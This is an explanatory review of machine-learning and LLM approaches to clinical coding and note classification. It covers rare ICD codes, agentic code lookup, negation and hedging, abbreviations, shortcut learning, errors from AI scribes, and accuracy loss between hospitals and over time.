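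All three classifiers also keep improving well beyond 100 cases. The newer figures do not refute the older finding, because one study measured the F1 of individual codes and the other pooled the codes in each group. But a few hundred training examples are not enough to assume that a code is safe to automate, since even the best classifier in the table has an F1 of only about 0.5 on codes with 101 to 500 cases.

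### Language models that look codes up

Human coders look up a condition in the ICD's alphabetical index, follow it to a code, and check that code against the full list and the official rules, so they don't have to memorize 70,000 codes. An LLM can follow the same procedure to assign a code without training cases for it.

Motzfeldt and colleagues built such a system, now usually called CodeSeeker, with four fixed steps. The LLM first copies passages that may justify a code. A search program finds the ten closest index terms for each passage, and the LLM chooses among them. The LLM then checks the resulting codes against the guidelines for the relevant chapter of the ICD and removes codes that exclude each other.

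Researchers tested an LLM-based coding system on charts in which experts had marked the evidence for every code. Using the largest LLM and choosing from about 1,000 codes, the system had a micro-F1 of 0.43 and a macro-F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.48 and 0.25 for PLM-ICD. So it was worse on common codes and slightly better on rare ones. Each system reproduced the experts' complete list for only 2% of charts. Choosing from 1,000 codes is also easier than a coder's real job. When the researchers gave a medium-sized LLM all 70,000 codes, its macro-F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.14.

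The LLM often failed to copy out evidence for mental disorders, including the words "depression" and "anxiety". It also missed "quit smoking", do-not-resuscitate orders, the names of blood thinners, and abbreviations such as "Hx of CVA" (a history of stroke). For cancers, injuries and the external causes of injuries, the main problem was the search program, which often missed the right index term even when given the passage that the experts had marked.

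### A test on rare codes and injuries

*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, the 2026 study by Yock and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison so far of classifiers and LLMs on rare codes. A random sample of notes would contain mostly common codes, so they chose 150 MIMIC-4 discharge summaries according to the rarest code in each. That code had at most 100 training cases in 50 of the summaries, 101 to 1,000 in another 50, and more than 1,000 in the remaining 50. They computed micro-F1 separately for rare, uncommon and common codes, using the same cutoffs. Each missed or wrongly assigned code counted as an error in that code's own frequency group.

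The researchers used a second set of 153 summaries to test codes for injuries, poisoning and their external causes. These codes often come in chains. For a patient who breaks a hip in a fall, the coder may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place. Many of the codes end in a character that must match across the chain. The rules require some of these codes even if nothing in the note prompts them. For example, the researchers instructed the LLMs to use an "unspecified place" code if the note does not give the place of the accident.

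The researchers compared PLM-ICD and CodeSeeker with an agent, an LLM that chooses its own next step. Its nine tools let it search the index and the special tables for drugs, tumours and external causes, read the guidelines, and check a code's full entry. It could submit only codes that its searches had returned, so it could not invent any. The table gives micro-F1 for PLM-ICD and two LLMs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They did not report injury results for CodeSeeker with GPT-5.2.

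| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common | Rare (injury set) | Uncommon (injury set) | Common (injury set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker, Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| CodeSeeker, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 | – | – | – |
| Agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| Agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.265 |

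CodeSeeker with Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high as PLM-ICD on rare codes, with confidence intervals of 0.50 to 0.61 and 0.17 to 0.28, respectively. This is strong evidence that looking codes up helps when training cases are scarce. But the result depends on the LLM, since GPT-5.2 scored only 0.341 with the same four steps.

CodeSeeker with Opus 4.6 failed almost completely on the injury set. Yock and colleagues attribute this to its fixed search step, which cannot retrieve the codes for causes and places. Motzfeldt and colleagues had already found that step weak on injuries. A hospital that chose CodeSeeker for its results on rare codes would miss nearly all of its injury codes, including common ones. The agent, using the same LLM, did much better on injuries but worse on rare codes in general. PLM-ICD, which does not look codes up, did at least as well as the agent on injuries, within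 the margin of error, and clearly better on common injury codes.

To measure how much the tools contributed, the researchers had three LLMs assign codes without them, from memory. On rare codes, F1 fell by about half for all three (from 0.354 to 0.182 for Opus 4.6). Opus 4.6 still found many of the rare conditions, with recall falling from 40% to 32%, but it assigned far more wrong codes, and its precision fell from 32% to 13%. On common codes the tools made little difference, and one LLM, Qwen 3.5 Plus, scored slightly higher without them.

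The effect was different in the injury set, where LLMs without tools found only 2 to 3% of the common codes, compared with 14 to 24% with tools. When the text describes a fall, an LLM seldom adds a code for where it happened.

### Where the agent loses codes

In the injury set, Yock and colleagues also found that no search had returned the right code for 66% of the injury codes the agent missed, 86% of the missed codes for how an injury happened and 83% of those for where it happened. The agent rarely used the index of external causes. Once it had found the right basic code, it hardly ever got the final character wrong.

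False alarms had another cause, since the agent had looked up and checked between 74% and 95% of the wrong codes before submitting them. A check against the ICD confirms that a code exists and shows its rules, but the LLM still has to judge whether the code fits the patient. Over the whole test, each LLM encountered between 63,000 and 178,000 candidate codes and submitted fewer than 4% of them. Only 36% to 56% of the submitted codes were correct.

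Some of these errors are debatable. One summary gave the diagnosis as colitis "vs" acute appendicitis. The agent coded both, which was correct because inpatient coders must treat a diagnosis that is uncertain at discharge as if it were confirmed. It also coded the patient's sleep apnoea, which the hospital's coders had left out, presumably because nobody treated it during the stay. This lowered the agent's precision on the note to 67%, although coding the apnoea was defensible. The two correct codes are a greater safety concern, because the patient's record now lists both diseases when the doctors may have believed in only one.

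Giving the agent PLM-ICD's suggestions as a starting point improved GPT-5.2's performance on rare codes but worsened Opus 4.6's. Without the suggestions, Opus 4.6 ran about 35 index searches per note and came across 59% of the rare codes. With them, it searched 31% less and instead checked the suggested codes, which seldom included the correct rare ones.

Depending on the LLM, 0 to 18% of the agent's sessions ended in a timeout, an error or a loop. When this happened, the software submitted whatever codes it had collected so far. In a hospital, such a list would look like a complete one unless the software marked it as unfinished.

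All the notes in the test come from one hospital, so its coders' omissions affect every score, and the injury set includes only one kind of chained coding. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the LLM scores may understate how well current systems perform. The researchers say that an expert must review every code before use.

### What the remedies achieve

Developers of trained classifiers have tried several ways to make up for missing cases. The simplest is to give the model each code's official description. In PLM-ICD, the values for each code come only from that code's training cases. Liu and Nguyen instead compute them from the description with a second text encoder. All codes share this encoder, so training on a note about a fractured left wrist also helps the model identify fractures of the right wrist, even if the training data contains none.

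This seems to help considerably. On all 26,085 codes, their model had a macro-F1 of 10.2%, compared with 6.3% for CoRelation, a classifier that models relations between codes. The two groups prepared the data differently, so the comparison is approximate.

A model that reads descriptions can also learn from records coded in another version of the ICD. Liu and Nguyen added two sets of notes with ICD-9 codes to the training data, although only 24% of ICD-9 codes have an exact match in ICD-10. Macro-F1 rose from 10.2% to 11.2%. On codes with fewer than 10 occurrences, with a simpler version of the model as the baseline, micro-F1 rose from 8.4% to 10.7%, a reported increase of 27%. A classifier with equal precision and recall at that level would still find only about one rare case in nine. Rare ICD-9 codes gained more, from 7.2% to 10.9%, but some of that gain may be spurious because the same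 patients may appear in both sets of ICD-9 notes.

CoLa-ICD supplements each code's official description with synonyms from a medical dictionary and with abbreviations and everyday phrases written by an LLM, so that "former smoker" can match a code called "personal history of tobacco use". Removing these terms lowered micro-F1 on codes with 1 to 10 training cases from 0.204 to 0.155, a larger effect than that of any other part of the system.

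As another remedy, Chen and colleagues link each rare code to the common codes that tend to occur with it and let the model use those codes. The links are stronger for codes that occur together more often. Combined with LLM-written descriptions, the links raised macro-F1 on MIMIC-4 from 6.3% to 7.7%. In a step-by-step test on MIMIC-3, the descriptions accounted for 0.9 percentage points of the gain.

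A model that predicts rare codes from diagnoses that often occur with them may assign a code because the patient resembles earlier cases, even if the note never mentions the disease. For example, acidosis often accompanies urea cycle disorder, a rare inherited disease, but most patients with acidosis do not have the disorder. The F1 score does not show this risk.

Cheng and colleagues, whose model also uses companion codes, tested what its predictions depend on by deleting the five tokens with the most attention. The score for rare codes fell by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.037 when they deleted five random tokens. The model therefore uses specific passages, but the test does not show how much of the remaining score comes from companion codes.

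Developers can also generate training examples for rare codes. Vo, Wu and Ding (2026), in *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes*, had an LLM write 89,952 discharge summaries covering 7,902 codes. To keep the combinations of diseases realistic, they copied the full set of codes from a real summary that contained the rare code. If there was none, they copied the set from a summary with a closely related code and replaced that code with the rare one.

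Vo and colleagues acknowledge that the gains were modest. Further training on the synthetic notes raised PLM-ICD's macro-F1 on MIMIC-3 from 10.4% to 11.1% and GKI-ICD's from 12.3% to 13.2%. They did not train the models for the same extra time on real notes, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the synthetic notes. An LLM that works from a code's description tends to repeat the description's wording, while doctors write in abbreviations and hints. In an earlier experiment that Vo and colleagues cite, clinicians found that summaries generated this way got the main concepts right but lacked variety and context.

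The most direct way to reduce errors on rare codes is to use more real data. *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026) used records from 1.8 million patients. That is far more than MIMIC contains, but a condition that affects one patient in 20,000 would still have only about 90 cases in a dataset of that size.

None of these remedies makes a trained classifier nearly as accurate on rare codes as on common ones. CodeSeeker with Opus 4.6 has produced the largest improvement so far, but its score of 0.560 is not directly comparable with the figures for codes with 10 cases or fewer, because Yock and colleagues counted codes with up to 100 training cases as rare.

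### How many cases a test needs

Even if a classifier were safe on a rare code, a hospital would struggle to show it. Suppose it tests the classifier on 10 notes with the code, and the classifier finds the code in all 10. If the true miss rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)^10. That chance falls to 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a classifier misses none of 10 test notes that carry a rare code, a hospital can say with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than about 26% of such notes. With one miss in 10, the limit rises to 39%. Bringing the limit below 5% takes 59 notes without a miss, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

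Very few codes have that many test cases. In Chen and colleagues' split, the test set has about 6% of the notes, so a code needs roughly 920 occurrences in the whole dataset to have 59 in the test set. Cheng and colleagues counted only 480 codes with more than 500 training cases. The test set could therefore show a miss rate below 5% for fewer than 2% of the codes in MIMIC-4, however good the classifier was.

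Pooling the rare codes gives a more precise estimate, as in Yock and colleagues' test, which had 233 cases of rare codes in its main set. But a pooled estimate doesn't show how well the classifier does on any one code. Recall is about 50% whether the classifier finds every case of half the codes and no case of the other half, or finds half the cases of each code. A doctor who relies on one code needs to know which of these is true.

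Hospitals have plenty of notes without a given rare code, but they still cannot establish that a classifier's flag for that code is trustworthy. If the classifier raises no false alarms in 7,851 such notes, its true false-alarm rate is below 0.04% with 95% confidence. If the code belongs in only one note out of 20,000, a rate below that limit could still produce almost eight false alarms for every true case.

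Testers can get more cases by searching years of records at several hospitals for notes with the code. This improves the estimate of sensitivity, but they still have to estimate precision from an ordinary sample of notes, because the collected cases make the condition look far more common than it is. The search also misses cases that coders didn't record, which can make the measured sensitivity too high.

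## Misread text: negation, copied passages and AI-written notes

A note can name a disease that the patient does not have. This invented note names five conditions:

> 68-year-old woman with a cough. Chest X-ray: no evidence of pneumonia. Possible heart failure, echo booked. Breast cancer 2009, treated. Mother had a stroke at 60. Known MR.

Only the last is a confirmed current condition, if MR means mitral regurgitation, a leaking heart valve. A program that searched only for disease names would label the patient with pneumonia, heart failure, breast cancer and stroke, and might miss the valve disease.

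The correct labels also depend on what they are used for. The ICD has separate codes for a personal history of cancer and a family history of stroke, so a coder can record both facts without giving the patient either disease. Under the US rules for inpatient stays, a coder would also code the heart failure if it was still "possible" at discharge, but an alert that recommends heart failure drugs should not treat the diagnosis as confirmed.

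Simple classifiers count words, and some also count pairs of neighbouring words so that "no pneumonia" differs from "pneumonia". This fails on a phrase like "no pleural effusion or pneumonia". After the software drops "or" as uninformative, the pairs are "no pleural", "pleural effusion" and "effusion pneumonia", and none connects "no" with "pneumonia". A model like PLM-ICD computes each token's vector from the surrounding words, so it can learn the connection. But its training data only assign codes to the whole note and do not mark which mentions of a disease are negated.

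### Negation

The traditional remedy is a rule-based program such as NegEx (2001), which looks for cues such as "no" and "denies" near a medical term and marks the term as negated. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) compared NegEx with newer methods on 12,592 mentions of medical conditions in hospital notes. One was a classifier trained on labelled mentions and built on BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical text. Another was GPT-4o, which received only instructions. The table gives F1 for four of the six types of mention.

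| The condition is | Mentions | NegEx | BioBERT classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 8,622 | – | 0.975 | 0.937 |
| Absent | 2,594 | 0.897 | 0.972 | 0.891 |
| Possible | 652 | – | 0.787 | 0.692 |
| Someone else's | 131 | – | 0.913 | 0.805 |

The researchers work for John Snow Labs, Talby's company, which sells models for this task. They disguised the medical terms in the notes before sending them to GPT-4o, because the dataset's rules forbid sharing it with cloud services. Disguising the terms may have lowered GPT-4o's score.

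Newer LLMs handle negation better. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers software that highlights 12 alarming words, such as "fracture" and "infarct", in radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. If the software ignores negation, up to 40% of the highlighted words can be false alarms. GPT-5.3 Chat, given ten examples, recognised the negated words with an F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.957 for Gemma 4 and 0.950 for Qwen3.6-Plus. Three smaller models that the researchers trained on 4,200 expert-labelled reports reached 0.982 to 0.985. One of these processed all 1,200 test reports for about one cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat cost $21.80.

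F1 gives equal weight to missed negations and false ones, but false ones are more dangerous here. A missed negation causes a needless alert, but if the software wrongly treats a finding as negated, staff get no alert about a real or suspected fracture. The published figures imply that GPT-5.3 Chat missed about 17 of the 1,160 negated words and wrongly treated about 43 of the roughly 1,200 others as negated, so most of its errors were of the more dangerous kind. The best trained model wrongly treated about 24 as negated.

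How a negation is written also affects whether a model recognises it. Gemma 4 recognised 97% of negations written as ordinary sentences but only 82% of those in shorthand, such as "(–) Metastasis". In Japanese primary care notes, many of an LLM's errors involved lists with one shared negation, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative", according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*. Even experts might disagree about whether "negative" applies to the diarrhoea as well as the nausea.

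Broad negations cause another kind of mistake. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested a model that checks statements against radiology reports. The model handled 125 of 131 constructed examples correctly, but when a chest report said "No acute osseous abnormality", it treated a broken thigh bone as ruled out, although the report did not cover the leg. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found that LLMs that correct errors in clinical notes still occasionally reverse the meaning of "no evidence of".

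Two other comparisons fit the same ranking. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, an LLM handled negation better than a rule-based program. In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, a model trained for German emergency notes beat two models without that training. A hospital with enough labelled examples therefore still has reason to train a small model for this step.

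Even a low error rate per negation can make the chance of an error high in a long note. If a classifier misreads 2% of negations and a note lists 30 symptoms the patient does not have, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, assuming the errors are independent.

### Hedging, past conditions and relatives

In Kocaman and colleagues' test, both the trained classifier and GPT-4o did much worse on "possible" conditions than on present or absent ones. One reason is that doctors use hedging words for diagnoses they have already accepted. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested a rule-based classifier with 122 patterns on 189 mentions that physicians had judged. In 11 of its 20 errors, the classifier marked a condition as possible because a phrase such as "likely" or "concerning for" was nearby, but the physicians considered it present.

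Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, describe the opposite problem. A doctor may write that a cancer recurrence is "unlikely" only because the patient has asked about it many times, and a model may take this to mean that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence. Better language models can reduce these errors but probably cannot eliminate them, because the words alone do not show what the doctor believes.

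The *ClinicalBench* classifier did well on past conditions (F1 0.966) and negation (0.970). Its F1 for family history was 0.900, but the sample included only about ten such mentions. Kocaman and colleagues had 131 mentions of other people's conditions, so their figures of 0.913 for the trained classifier and 0.805 for GPT-4o are more reliable.

Labelling a whole note takes more than reading each mention correctly. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 LLMs whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 notes from two US institutions. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, with an F1 of 0.725. Some conditions had to be inferred from a drug or a laboratory result, which is harder than recognising a negated word. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current LLMs may score higher. Still, an F1 of 0.97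 on negation does not show that a classifier labels whole notes nearly as well.

### Abbreviations

"MR" in the invented note could also mean "mister" or "modified release", a type of tablet, as *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* points out. People misread abbreviations too, and the same paper cites a Malaysian survey in which 9 to 12% of physicians had made a wrong diagnosis or given a wrong treatment because of an abbreviation.

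Abbreviations are often part of the evidence for a code, so classifiers cannot simply ignore them. In *ACE-ICD*, Le, Haddadan and Thieu (2025) found an abbreviation in 22% of the MIMIC-3 passages that experts had marked as the reason for a code. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B to write out the abbreviations in discharge summaries, and it produced the exact reference wording for 60.8%. This understates its ability, since "deep vein thrombosis" counted as wrong when the reference was "deep venous thrombosis", but a more lenient measure raised the figure by at most four percentage points. Some expansions were plainly wrong, such as "office of personnel administration" for "opa", a tube that keeps the airway open.

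Even these imperfect expansions were useful for training. Le and colleagues trained a coding classifier on both the original and expanded versions of each note, and penalised it for scoring the two differently. F1 rose for 39 of the 50 most common codes, including from 12.7% to 33.4% for a history of tobacco use. Expansions by a much smaller LLM, which got fewer than one in five right, made the classifier worse.

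This section has no comparable figures for how often a current LLM assigns a wrong code because it misread an abbreviation. The 60.8% cannot be converted into a coding error rate, because an expansion error causes no coding error if the term is unrelated to any code.

### Learned shortcuts

A classifier can also assign the right label for a bad reason, because training teaches it to use any wording that predicts the label, whether or not that wording describes the disease.

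In an invented example, two surgeons each write 100 operation notes. The first does 80 cleft lip repairs and dictates "the family wished to proceed" in every note, whatever the operation. The second does 10 and never uses the phrase. The phrase then appears in 80 of the 90 notes on lip repairs and in 20 of the 110 others, so it is about five times as common in lip repair notes as in the rest. A classifier that learns this association will raise the lip repair score for every patient of the first surgeon, including those who had a different operation.

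Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, trained a classifier to recognise the type of procedure from 630 operation notes on 311 children at Duke University Hospital. Its AUROC was 0.93, and most of the influential words described the surgery. But the heavily weighted phrases also included "wish proceed" and "take operative", fragments of ordinary sentences left after the software removed words like "to" and "the". Cox and colleagues suspect that these phrases reflect a template or a surgeon's habits, but they did not measure how much of the classifier's accuracy depended on them.

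Several surgeons wrote the notes and the templates changed between 2016 and 2024, so any one phrase is a less reliable clue. The risk was greater in a second classifier, which separated first lip repairs from revisions and reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Notes by the same surgeon or about the same child could appear in both its training and test data. The researchers warn that the score may be too optimistic.

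Section headings can become shortcuts in the same way. If a hospital's template prints "Chemotherapy plan" in every note from the cancer ward, a classifier can learn to predict cancer from the heading, even for a patient who was there only because other wards were full. Testing the classifier on the same hospital's notes will not reveal the problem, because the heading is a useful clue in those notes too. The problem appears when the hospital changes its template or another hospital adopts the classifier.

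A classifier that relies on headings can also fail to read a note at all if they are missing or badly formatted. The Duke software used headings to find the description of the operation, and it failed on 26 of the original 656 notes. In 15 of these the heading was badly formatted, for example in lower case, and in 8 there was no identifiable heading. The researchers could leave these notes out of their study, but a hospital would need the software to report them as unread, because a missing label otherwise looks the same as a negative one.

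### Copied and truncated text

Electronic records let clinicians copy yesterday's note into today's, so an old finding can appear many times. Suppose a doctor writes "possible pneumonia" on the first day and colleagues copy the sentence on each of the next four days, although a scan on the third day ruled pneumonia out. The record then contains the outdated sentence five times and the scan result once. If a classifier with label attention gives these six sentences equal weight, five-sixths of its summary for the pneumonia code comes from the outdated sentence.

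Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which repeated text made trained models less accurate at clinical prediction. There is little other direct evidence on classifiers.

Copying also produces near-identical training examples. In *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, an earlier paper from the Kaohsiung coding project, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) removed discharge summaries that closely resembled another one with the same codes. This cut the training set from 100,656 to 85,820 (15%), with the largest reduction among cancer codes. If one of two near-copies is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the test partly measures memorization. The effect may be small for some tasks. When Weng and colleagues removed patients who appeared in both the training and test sets, F1 for negation changed by no more than 0.006.

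Repetition makes records longer, and some models cannot take in a long record. The Kaohsiung researchers capped the input at 2,048 tokens because their hardware was limited. Of the 65,459 summaries that had all five standard sections, 14%, or about 9,200 patient stays, exceeded the cap. The software shortened them by first removing the sections that professional coders had ranked least important, starting with the account of the treatment.

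This order makes sense for coding because the codes depend mainly on the discharge diagnosis. But the part that the software cuts may contain the only description of a complication that arose during treatment. Patients with complicated illnesses probably also have longer summaries, so they are likely to lose more text than other patients.

Current LLMs accept much longer inputs, so truncation is rarer. In Mukherjee and colleagues' test, only 3 of the 380 notes were too long for GPT-4. But a model may not use all of the text it accepts. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs were least reliable at retrieving information from the middle of a long input.

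### Errors that AI scribes add

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. The UK recordings used actors as patients. Other AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each reported error. In 31.3% of the notes, there was at least one error that the panel did not refute. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, many of which a real patient record would have prevented, the figure was 24.8%.

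A classifier cannot detect several of these errors from the note. In one case the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded both as denied. Even a classifier that handles negation perfectly would conclude that the patient had neither. Other notes attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother, or recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinician had only planned it. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient, so a classifier could not have found it.

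The overall error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues told the same reviewing model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of suspected errors that it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Two clinicians checked 33 of the accepted errors and agreed with 32, which suggests that the strict count contains few false positives. Their check does not show how many errors the strict standard missed.

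Some of the corrections clinicians make to AI drafts before signing them change how certain the text sounds. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts with final notes in 62,811 note sections from University of California clinics. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections went from no hedging to some, and 3,135 lost all of it. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which could change the label assigned by a classifier that separates probable from doubtful diagnoses.

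Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make the drafts less certain. Their evidence is weaker than the counts of hedging terms suggest, because the clinicians' replacements were longer, at 5.45 words per section compared with 3.8. Hedging terms made up about 2.9% of the words before editing and 3.0% afterwards. The list of terms also included everyday words such as "or" and "if".

### AI-written text as input for other models

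Once a scribe's note is in the record, other software may read it. Liu and colleagues tested the effects of this in an experiment published in November 2026. They added AI-written text to the records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-3, which predates AI-written notes. An LLM then read each record and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers compared the result with what the same model wrote from a matched record without the added text.

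In the first part, they inserted AI summaries of the earlier notes until these made up 5% to 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied human text or template text in the same places. The AI summaries made the output slightly worse for all seven models tested. When summaries made up 50% of the record, the main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied human text. Copied and template text had little effect. This differs from the 2022 finding on trained prediction models, so results from one kind of model may not hold for the other.

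The content of the summaries caused this. When an AI reworded the copied human notes without changing their content, the models' output hardly changed. When the record included AI summaries, the models wrote longer texts with more statements that were absent from the doctors' own version, but the share of statements that contradicted that version barely changed.

In the second part, an AI added a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's record, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. Some of the added diagnoses were related to the patient's main disease, meaning they often accompany it, and others were unrelated, meaning they seldom do. The main model, Gemma 4 26B, repeated 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5%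 to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The two models with the most accurate summaries repeated the most added diagnoses, perhaps because they were more thorough.

The models almost always kept the record's tentative wording, and they turned a possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases. But a clinician who reviewed 24 cases found that an unsupported diagnosis had reached the summary in seven of them, a problem the usual quality scores did not reveal. The clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

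The clinician also considered 10 of the 24 added diagnoses reasonable or already supported by the record, so the reported rates include some additions that were not really errors. The added text nearly always used the official ICD title, which doctors rarely do.

Liu and colleagues tested models that write summaries, not classifiers, so the 24.6% does not estimate how often a classifier would assign a false code. A summariser can leave out a doubtful diagnosis, but a coding classifier has to score every code on its list. If the classifier reads the full record, its input will always include the added diagnosis, and classifiers handle "possible" conditions less reliably than present or absent ones. If it reads only the discharge summary, its input will include the diagnosis only when the summariser has repeated it.

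The US coding rule for uncertain diagnoses could make a scribe's error worse. If a scribe adds "possible heart failure" to a note and a summariser repeats it with the same caution, a classifier that correctly follows the rule will code heart failure. The patient's record then contains a code for a condition no doctor suspected, although only the scribe made a mistake.

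## Loss of accuracy between hospitals and over time

A classifier trained on one hospital's notes can work well there but fail on another hospital's notes, or on notes the same hospital writes five years later. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Hospitals have long differed in their patients, vocabulary and coding habits, and AI-written notes are a more recent source of shift.

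### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the text of a note and y for its label, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The probability of meeting a certain text together with a certain label factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of notes, P(x), changes, but the relationship between notes and their correct labels, P(y | x), does not. For example, doctors at one hospital may write "heart failure" and those at another "CCF" (congestive cardiac failure). A clinician would label both notes the same way, but a classifier may miss "CCF" if the term was rare in its training data. A classifier trained on scripted patient messages can have the same problem with real ones.

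In prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, if an influenza classifier is trained in winter and used in summer, fewer patients will have influenza, but those with it will describe the same symptoms.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same text should get a different label. For example, one hospital's coders may code sleep apnoea that nobody treated during the stay, while another hospital's coders leave it out. This kind of shift is the hardest to notice because the notes can look the same as before, and only new labels show the change. Hospitals usually differ in all three ways.

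### Prevalence and precision

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients. The condition affects 10% of patients at the first hospital and 1% at the second.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cases flagged | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

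Precision falls only because the second hospital has a tenth as many true cases and slightly more patients who could be falsely flagged.

If prevalence is the only thing that differs, a simple formula corrects the classifier's probabilities. It uses odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. With π for the prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of the condition given the text = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

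The first factor stays the same under pure prevalence shift. Moving from a prevalence of π₁ to π₂ therefore changes only the second:

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

In the example, the formula divides the odds by 11. A patient with a probability of 67% (odds of 2) at the first hospital has a probability of 15% (odds of 0.18) at the second.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it leaves their ranking unchanged and cannot restore the lost precision. The second hospital would need a classifier with a specificity of about 99.5% to reach 67% precision again at a sensitivity of 0.90.

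The formula gives wrong answers if the original probabilities were wrong or if the cases themselves differ. A hospital that sees milder cases will have notes with weaker wording, which changes P(x | y). The formula also fails when a change in coding habits is mistaken for a change in prevalence. At the hospitals where the share of patients with an anaemia code rose from 4% to 12%, it would more than triple the estimated odds of anaemia for every patient, including those with no sign of it.

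Developers can also use the wrong starting prevalence when correcting a model's scores, because they often add or remove training examples to balance the classes. *Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (Fernandes, Turley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates from a day's notes whether a patient's consciousness was mildly, moderately or severely impaired. Each class made up a third of the training data, but in the test data from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, 89% of patient days were mild and 5% severe. Developers correcting such a model's scores have to start from the class proportions in the balanced training set, not the hospital's true rates.

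Prevalence also affects some accuracy measures, such as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity. The same model by Fernandes and colleagues had an AUPRC of 0.76 at Mass General Brigham and 0.87 on MIMIC-3, where 32% of days were severe. The researchers attribute the different patterns of error at the two institutions mainly to the mix of patients.

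### A coding model in a second hospital

Dai and colleagues (2025) trained several coding models on discharge summaries written at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, between April 2019 and March 2021. They tested the models, without retraining, on later summaries from the same hospital and on summaries from a hospital in Taitung, another Taiwanese city. The best model was a version of BioMistral that read all five sections of the summary. One of the baselines was BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

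| | Kaohsiung, October–December 2024 | Taitung, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral, F1 on all codes | 0.779 | 0.636 |
| BioMistral, F1 on the 50 most common codes | 0.920 | 0.757 |
| BioMistral, main diagnosis correct | 73% | 57% |
| BERT, precision | 0.875 | 0.137 |

BioMistral had an F1 of 0.802 on test summaries from the training period. Its score fell by about 0.02 over roughly four years at the same hospital, and was a further 0.14 lower in Taitung. A shortage of training cases does not explain the drop in Taitung, because the score fell just as much on the 50 most common codes. Errors in the main diagnosis can affect payment, because that code strongly influences the patient's diagnosis-related group.

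BERT had the highest precision of all the models on the later Kaohsiung summaries, where most of the codes it assigned were correct. But its F1 there was only 0.421, which implies that it found about 28% of the codes. In Taitung it found fewer than a fifth of the codes, and about six in seven of the codes it assigned were wrong. A hospital that wanted few false codes and looked only at the Kaohsiung results might have chosen BERT, even though it performed worst elsewhere.

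The Kaohsiung score may be too favourable. By late 2024, the hospital's coders were using a prototype of the system in their daily work, and they may have accepted suggested codes that they would not have chosen themselves. If so, the real loss over time is larger than 0.02 and the real difference between the hospitals is smaller than 0.14.

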